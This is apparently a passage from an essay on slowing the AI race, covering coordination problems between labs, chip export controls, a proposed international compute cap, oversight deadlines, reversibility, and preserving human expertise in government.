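Meadows's list describes places to intervene in one system and doesn't cover a rival who responds to a change by doing the opposite. Two AI companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, yet each gains by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint that the labs can't manage alone.

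In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary, but The Decoder reports that it does not call for a pause. The statement points out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the means to coordinate do not yet exist.

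A measure meant to slow an AI race between states can intensify it. Kilian argues that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China created a black market and sped up the development of China's own chip industry. The restrictions may still have slowed Chinese AI overall, but an analyst who looked only at the US side would have missed these effects.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training, track chips to verify compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The paper argues that this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warns that new methods could weaken it. The low computing figures for recent Claude models suggest this concern is justified.

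A deadline differs from the delays on Meadows's list because a measure that arrives after it has no leverage, whatever its rank. In the example above, capability overtakes oversight after 2.8 years, so a law that takes three years to pass and enforce is too late. Illinois's audits begin about eighteen months after the governor signed the state's law. Paz adds that an intervention that would have worked early may fail once companies and institutions have organized themselves around a technology. The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to postpone the deadline. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power among more companies and countries.

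Reversibility also matters when people are unsure which way to push. A government can lift a pace limit that turns out to be unnecessary, though it can't bring back patients who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. Lost skills and institutions may be impossible to restore, which favours a limit when imposing one unnecessarily and failing to impose a necessary one seem about equally likely and equally harmful.

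The proposals made since Kulveit and colleagues' warning mostly concern how capable AI becomes. They would slow the decline in governments' dependence on their people but not reverse it. A government could also act on that dependence directly. For example, a tax office that has replaced 1,000 inspectors with AI could keep 200 of them handling a share of real cases every year to maintain their skills. At $100,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, and they could train others if the office decided to return the work to people.
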